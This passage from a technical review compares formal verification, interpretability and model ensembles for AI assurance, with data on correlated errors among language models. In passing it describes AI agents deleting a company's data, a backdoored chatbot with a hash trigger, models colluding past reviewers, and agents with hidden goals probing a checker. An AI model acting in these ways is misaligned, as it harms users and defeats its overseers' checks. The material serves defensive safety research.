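k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

A panel's effective size is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's. Here the correlation between judges, φ, was 0.391, so nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Five were equivalent to about 2.0. With more judges at the same correlation, the effective size would approach 1/φ, or about 2.6, but never reach it.

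All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate overall, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best judge was clearly more accurate than the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

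The questions were unusually contentious because Kohli chose equal numbers with low, medium and high disagreement among people, so some of the panel's answers that were counted as errors were defensible. But the panel was also worth about two independent votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

Models that read images also share mistakes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) found that 17 of them from eight families were worth about three independent voters. On one benchmark, the best model was right but the vote was wrong on 2.5% of questions, often because the five models from one family outvoted it. Giving each family one vote corrected about a quarter of these cases but introduced mistakes on easier questions.

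Adding models can therefore leave a permanent error rate. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, proved this for true-or-false questions under a standard statistical model. Each language model has a hidden score on every question and errs when the score falls below a threshold. If every pair of scores has correlation ρ and every model errs with probability ε, then the error rate of even the best possible combination approaches

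Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ)

as the number of models grows. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For models that each err 20% of the time, with a ρ of 0.5, the limit is about 12%.

### When every model fails

Even a system that requires unanimity gives a wrong answer when every model makes the same mistake. The rate at which all the models fail together is therefore an upper limit on how often such a system gives a wrong answer. It is also a lower limit on the error rate of any method that picks one of the models' answers, because such a method can't be right when every model is wrong.

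Correlations between pairs don't determine this rate. Suppose three models answer 100 questions. Each gets 10 wrong, and each pair gets 2 of the same questions wrong. The shared errors can be arranged in two ways:

| | All pairs share the same 2 questions | Each pair shares a different 2 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per model | 10 | 10 |
| Shared errors per pair | 2 | 2 |
| Correlation between each pair | 0.11 | 0.11 |
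| Questions that at least two models get wrong | 2 | 6 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 2 | 0 |

The correlations alone do not distinguish these cases. Yet a system that requires unanimity is safe in the right-hand column and can fail in the left-hand one, while majority voting may do worse in the right-hand column.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often 67 models from 21 providers, including the strongest public models of June 2026, all failed on the same problem. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, all 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%.

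A few questions that defeat everyone could explain the gap. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model errs independently 20% of the time. Then m models all fail with probability

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵐ

This is 8.8% for two models and almost exactly 5% for ten, and adding more models cannot bring it below 5%. The usual statistical model assumes that difficulty varies smoothly, so its prediction falls towards zero as the ensemble grows. In Chen's data, the prediction was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for 67.

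Seventeen is a small number of problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the 5.2% figure is 3.0% to 8.1%. An error in the answer key or the automatic grader would also count against all 67 models. The models may also have given different wrong answers, which requiring all of them to agree would catch.

Multiple-choice tests can hide ignorance that models share, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one model is likely to guess correctly. Chen found no question that every model got wrong in a set of multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options from 79 of these questions and asked for free answers, every model failed on 10 of them (12.7%). Most questions that people ask chatbots come without options.

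### Reading activations instead of answers

Two models could give the same wrong answer for different internal reasons. If so, reading their activations might expose errors that comparing their answers would miss. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which predict from a model's activations whether a claim is true. They tested 15 open models from five families on five sets of claims, and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own yes-or-no answers.

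The models tended to say yes, which inflates false agreement, so the researchers adjusted each model's threshold until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Splitting these figures with the formula shows where the improvement came from:

| | Answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap expected from independent errors | 9.3% | 5.4% |
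| Extra overlap from correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| False agreement | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Correlation ρ | 0.25 | 0.28 |

The probes made fewer mistakes than the models did, but their mistakes were at least as correlated, so almost all of the gain came from accuracy. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, since the researchers trained them on labelled claims, while the models answered without examples or written reasoning.

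Pairing models from different families helped little. It lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, false agreement was slightly higher across families than within them. The rate varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. A developer therefore can't assume that models from different companies make different mistakes, and has to measure how much the errors of the particular models overlap.

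Measuring how often models share errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partially avoided this requirement by asking models about opposites, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. But the method misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones. Once the researchers had corrected for the tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30% and 78% of false agreement in the models' answers, depending on the dataset. It caught as little as 5% for the probes, which rarely contradict themselves.

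### Likely causes

Some questions are hard or misleading for everyone. The 27 student programmers were not trained on a common dataset, yet they made the same mistakes and named similar parts of the task as the hardest. Difficulty probably also explains part of the overlap between language models' mistakes. But in Kohli's main test, it explained only 7% to 14% of the accuracy lost to correlation, and at most about a third on the other sets of questions. Those figures measure difficulty by how much people disagreed, so they miss questions that are easy for people but hard for models.

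Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys can also create apparent shared errors, because two good models will both be marked wrong when the key is wrong. This may partly explain why more accurate models make more similar mistakes, since bad questions account for a larger share of their remaining errors. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Gorbett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between probes on a set of simple factual statements with almost no labelling errors.

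There is good evidence that models with shared methods and origins make more of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that, on the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. In Bugaud's study, the average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them, so most of the correlation was present even between models with different architectures.

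Shared training data plausibly explains the rest, since companies collect much of the same public text. But none of these studies trained otherwise identical models on different data to see whether they shared fewer errors. An attacker who plants text on websites that two companies collect might also put the same hidden trigger into both their models.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, could pass on mistakes directly, but the evidence that it does is circumstantial. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although they knew of no public link between the two. That is hard to explain without a common origin, but it doesn't show what the origin was. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*,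 also suspect that distillation and similar training methods have made models more alike, but call this an intuition.

### Choosing models that differ

Tieman and Markou looked for ways to choose a more diverse ensemble without knowing the right answers in advance. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well pairs of responses compress together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

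(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose x compresses to 100 bytes and y to 120. If they share a lot of structure, the joined text might compress to 150 bytes, giving a distance of 50/120, or about 0.42. If they share none, it compresses to about 220 bytes and the distance is 1. The researchers then removed the part of the distance that they could predict from byte-shuffled copies of the same responses. The remainder reflects how the models organise their text, rather than its length or which characters it uses.

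One study ranked all 501,942 possible groups of five models by diversity and compared the 200 most diverse with random groups of similar ability. On ten benchmarks, majority votes by the diverse groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the random groups. They also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6.

This is a real improvement that takes almost no extra work, since a developer who runs five models anyway only has to choose them differently. But it removes only one wrong answer in ten, whereas adding a nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, means removing nine in ten. The gain is modest partly because the 38 models were fairly similar, which left little diversity to select.

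The gain also depended on the voting rule. Under majority voting, a model that disagrees can stop a wrong majority from forming. When the researchers required four of the five models to agree, the diverse groups abstained more often and were no more accurate on the questions they answered. A developer could get the same result by making a less diverse ensemble abstain more. This matters for high-stakes systems, which are most likely to use a strict rule.

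Diversity can make an ensemble less accurate if it brings in weaker models. Chen tried all 455 groups of three from a pool of 15 models. Two weaker models often outvoted the strong one, and on average a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on a hard benchmark and 2 points less accurate on an easier mixture of questions.

Diversity helped among models of similar accuracy. Chen compared votes by three different models with votes over three answers from the best single model. The error correlation was 0.42 between different models and 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, and the different models' votes were on average 2.7 points more accurate. On MATH-500, where the different models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and could have been due to chance.

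Turkmen and colleagues proved that if errors were independent, the best ensemble of a given size would consist of the most accurate models. Real errors are correlated, so a less accurate model can be worth including in place of a more accurate one, but only if it is right often enough where the others fail. Their selection method therefore uses labelled questions to add one model at a time, choosing whichever provides the most new information about the right answers. It beat choosing by accuracy alone on medical questions, general knowledge and film reviews.

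## How the three routes compare and combine

Choosing more diverse models for an ensemble can't remove a mistake that every available model makes. A proof or an audit might catch it, but each also misses some kinds of mistakes. The best route therefore depends on the system and the kind of failure people are worried about.

### Four cases

Of the three routes, verification best suits the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, because they are small and engineers know what the right advice is in many situations. A certificate covers every encounter in its range, but it doesn't help if a sensor reports the wrong distance, or if a series of turns that each meet the specification still ends in a collision.

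An audit would add little, because a verifier can test most suspicions about such a small network directly. A second network could catch an isolated mistake, but if both networks learned from the same table of advice, both would copy its errors. The aircraft would also need a safe fallback for when the networks disagreed. It could look up the answer in the original table, but that would make the networks unnecessary.

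Suppose an attacker has trained a chatbot to give harmful instructions in the rare case that a hash of the prompt begins with 30 zero bits. Exact verifiers can't handle a network as large as a language model, and nobody can fully specify what counts as harmful. An auditor might notice the hash calculation, but would have to pick it out from billions of other calculations.

Ensembling is the best option here. A model from another developer almost certainly lacks this trigger, so consensus sampling would block the harmful answer without anyone knowing what it looks like. The method fails if both models learned the trigger from the same poisoned web pages, or if one is a modified copy of the other. It is also impractical for long answers, because the system would nearly always abstain.

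Ensembling, transparency and formal verification can all miss an error that every model shares. Medical textbooks once blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. In the 1980s, researchers showed that a bacterium causes many of them. Models trained only on the older textbooks would all give the same wrong answer, and their agreement would make it look more reliable. An audit would find no deception, because the models would be repeating what the textbooks taught. A robustness certificate could show only that small changes to the question don't change the wrong answer.

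Verification helps where a calculation can settle the question. If every model in an ensemble accepts a false theorem, a proof checker will still reject their proofs. But if a medical fact is missing from the training data, none of the three routes can supply it, and someone has to do the experiment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions a July 2025 incident in which an AI agent wiped out a software company's data. A checker could have prevented this with a simple rule against deleting anything without a person's approval. But a checker can't prevent harm that no rule covers, or harm done through a tool whose description in the checker is wrong.

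An activation monitor might show that an agent intends to get around the rules, but only if the monitor can recognise that intention. A second model could review each action before the agent takes it, though the two models might misread the same instruction or cooperate to get past the check.

One proposal for agents combines a specification with an ensemble. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and colleagues suggest a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own and estimates the probability that a proposed action breaks a safety rule under any plausible interpretation of the rule. For example, "don't share customer data" might or might not cover a table of averages. The system would block sharing the table if either interpretation made a violation likely enough. This makes the rule's exact wording less important but causes more false alarms, and the system still has to consider the right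 interpretation.

### The routes side by side

| | Verification | Transparency | Ensembling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim it supports | Every input in a stated range, or every accepted output, meets a specification | A behaviour has a particular internal cause, or an audit found no sign of a particular problem | A bad output gets through only if enough models fail together |
| Main assumption | The specification and the description of the system or world are right | The explanation is faithful and leaves out nothing important | Enough of the models are safe on each input, and abstaining is safe |
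| Cost in computation | From milliseconds to more than the verifier's time limit | High for training the tools, low for running a probe | Every extra model adds its full running cost |
| Cost in performance | Certifiable image classifiers lose much of their accuracy | Little or none if people only read the activations | Abstentions, such as 27% of questions for three independent models that are each 90% accurate |
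| Largest systems so far | 138 million parameters for narrow properties, billions with looser methods, and outputs from models of any size | Leading commercial language models, but only in part | Leading commercial language models |
| How a failure looks from outside | A valid certificate for a system that does harm | A convincing explanation or a clean audit | Confident agreement on a wrong answer |

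The failures in the last row are dangerous because they look like success. Each route can also fail visibly, as when a verifier runs out of time, most of a circuit remains unexplained, or an ensemble abstains. These failures make a system less useful, but people can see them and know not to rely on it.

Developers who want fewer visible failures may end up with more hidden ones. For example, they could narrow the range of a specification until the verifier finishes, or let an ensemble answer when most of its members agree instead of requiring all of them to. The system would then look more reliable, but its developers would have less reason to trust it.

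### Whether the routes fail together

The usual argument for combining the routes is that they rest on different assumptions, so one may catch what another misses. Some evidence supports this. Google's probe and language model together missed fewer requests for help with cyberattacks than the language model did alone, and Gross and colleagues used their understanding of small models to shorten proofs about those models.

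How much a combination helps depends on how often the checks miss the same failures. If two checks each miss 10% of failures, the formula for false agreement gives the share that both miss as 1% if their misses are independent, 3.7% if the correlation between their misses is 0.3, and 10% if they always miss the same ones. Checks designed to catch each other's misses can do better than independent ones, because the correlation can be negative. In this example, it is −1/9 when each check catches everything the other misses.

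Developers could estimate how often two checks miss the same failure by planting failures and counting how many get past both. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends building test models with hidden triggers to find out whether safety methods detect them. If none of about 300 planted failures gets past both checks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such failures would. This holds only for failures like the planted ones, and failures that nobody has imagined are more likely to get past both checks.

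Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked which safety techniques fail under the same conditions, a question they believed nobody had studied in its own right. They chose seven alignment techniques and seven conditions that might make them fail, then judged from the literature, without running experiments, whether each condition creates a non-negligible chance that each technique fails. The conditions include a sudden jump in AI abilities, deception that emerges early in training, collusion between AI systems, safety training that generalises in dangerous ways, and developers' unwillingness to accept a technique's drawbacks.

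Three inexpensive techniques shared five of the seven conditions: reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's ratings of its outputs), a version that uses an AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Using all three therefore adds less protection than three independent techniques would. Scientist AI and Christiano's amplification had the fewest weaknesses apart from their high cost.

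The most promising pair was debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, which finds activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty and changes them. In Dung and Mai's table, dangerous generalisation from safety training is the only condition under which both fail. They recommend more research on combining the two, but it is unclear whether debate works in practice.

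Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some of its verdicts are uncertain. For example, they list amplification as safe from deception and collusion in their table but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Two techniques that share a failure condition may also rarely fail together, because early deception might defeat one 1% of the time and the other 90%. The study doesn't assess formal verification or ensembles, so it is only indirect evidence about the three routes.

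Some conditions, such as unfamiliar inputs, would defeat all three routes. A formal certificate doesn't apply outside the range of inputs it covers, a probe may give wrong results on activations unlike those it was trained on, and models in an ensemble may make the same mistake if their training was similar.

A mistaken belief among the developers can also undermine all three routes. A team that thought stress caused ulcers might write that into the specification, see nothing suspicious in an audit, and take agreement among the ensemble's models as confirmation.

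Relying on one language model could create a similar problem. Developers now use language models to write specifications, audit other models and give second opinions. If the same model does all three jobs, a single blind spot can defeat every check. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* warns that nobody has verified the alignment of the AIs that oversee other AIs, and that the problem is growing as developers use AI for more of their safety work.

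A deceptive model with a hidden goal might fool an auditor or collude with the other members of an ensemble, but a correct proof holds regardless of the model's goals. This is the best reason to include a proof wherever someone can write a useful specification.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers begin with an overall claim and divide it into smaller ones until evidence supports each of them directly. Suppose a company wants to show that its agent will leak customer data on no more than one task in a million. It could argue as follows:

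1. **Proof:** No plan that the checker accepts sends private data outside the company, provided that the checker's model of the agent's tools is right.
2. **Testing:** On ordinary tasks, an error in that model lets a leak through at most once in 10,000 tasks.
3. **Redundant model:** A model from another developer reviews every accepted plan and stops 99% of the leaks that the checker misses.
4. **Internal audit:** Auditors found no sign that the agent is looking for gaps in the checker.

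Multiplying the figures from testing and the redundant model gives

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

The calculation depends on the audit, even though the audit adds no number to it. An agent trying to leak data would look for plans that the checker gets wrong, so the failure rate on ordinary tasks would not predict its behaviour.

The audit is also the weakest part of the argument. Suppose that 1% of agents built this way have such a goal, and that the audit would detect it half the time, with no false alarms. AI auditors have found planted behaviours at roughly that rate. After a clean audit, the probability that the agent has the goal is

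(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 0.5%

If an agent with this goal gets a leak past the other checks on one task in 1,000, the possibility of a hidden goal alone adds an average of five leaks per million tasks, five times the company's limit. Nobody can calculate the true risk, because the real value of the 1% figure is unknown. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability, and a clean audit could easily produce such confidence.

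The 99% figure for the redundant model is uncertain because it has to hold for the leaks that the checker misses, which may be unusually hard to spot. For example, if both rely on the same list of internal folders, a mistake in the list could make both miss the same leak. If the redundant model stopped only half of the leaks that the checker missed, the risk would rise to one in 20,000.

The company could avoid assuming that risks are independent by adding them instead of multiplying them. If a harm can happen in only two ways, with probabilities of one in a million and two in a million, its total probability is at most three in a million, however the two are related. But adding can't show that several layers of protection reduce the same risk. For that, the company needs to know how often the layers fail together. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* lists measuring the joint success of several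 controls as a direction for research.

### What officials and experts ask for

Official documents put more weight on testing and monitoring than on any of the three routes. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, calls red-teaming a pillar of modern risk assessment, though it says red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities. It describes quantitative verification, including formal proof, as neither common nor practical for the most advanced AI systems, and says it is unclear how much interpretability adds to simpler methods. Its chapter on verification doesn't include ensembling among the methods.

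The 2025 edition gave a somewhat more hopeful assessment of interpretability, saying it could help build safety cases if it became thorough enough. Its assessment of formal verification was much the same. It described verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", but said that current methods could not give strong assurance about the most advanced systems.

A companion to the 2026 *Singapore Consensus* sets out ten principles for agents, many of which concern limiting what an agent can do and being able to step in. They include giving the agent as few permissions as possible, keeping records that others can audit, monitoring the agent as it runs, and being able to interrupt it. According to the *Consensus*, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better research alone won't be enough if developers don't use those methods.

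Experts also favoured practical work in *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025). Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers rated areas of AI safety research from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and tractable if about $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. *Expert Survey* multiplied the two scores to rank the 76 areas with enough ratings.

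| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 4 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 13 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 3.75 | 3.75 | 35 |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 54 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 | 3.17 | 60 |

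Respondents scored applying interpretability much higher than analysing features and circuits. They rated formal verification slightly more important but much less tractable than uncertainty quantification, the ranked area closest to ensembling. They disagreed most about verifiable architectures.

Only four to twelve people rated each of these areas, so small differences mean little. The two-year, $10 million test also puts long-term research at a disadvantage. The survey ended before language models made proofs about software much easier to produce, so experts might now rate verification as more tractable, at least for checking code.

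Aviation authorities have long experience of approving safety-critical systems. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), in a paper for a conference of these authorities in September 2026, recommends asking for evidence in proportion to the risk. Applicants would describe the system's purpose and limits, show that the training data represent its intended use, and provide evidence that it works in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions. EASA also wants explanations suited to the people using the system, and monitoring after it enters service. It adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

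EASA may not require formal approval for an AI tool if people or other systems fully and independently verify its outputs. If an organisation relies on unchecked outputs for a safety-related task, the tool needs approval at a level that matches the risk. By the same reasoning, mathematicians can use a proof from an unreliable model once a checker has accepted it.

In *IPC Project ForMuLA*, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace also used formal methods, along with statistics, to assess a neural network that estimates how much longer the mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment will last. They assessed its stability, its robustness and whether it behaved as intended. The network supports maintenance on the ground and doesn't control an aircraft in flight.

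The European rules are not yet final. EASA's first proposal, from November 2025, covers systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet published its responses in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. In draft guidance from June, EASA (2026) also considers more automated operations, including some with no person present. In those, a system that abstains can't hand the decision to a pilot on board.
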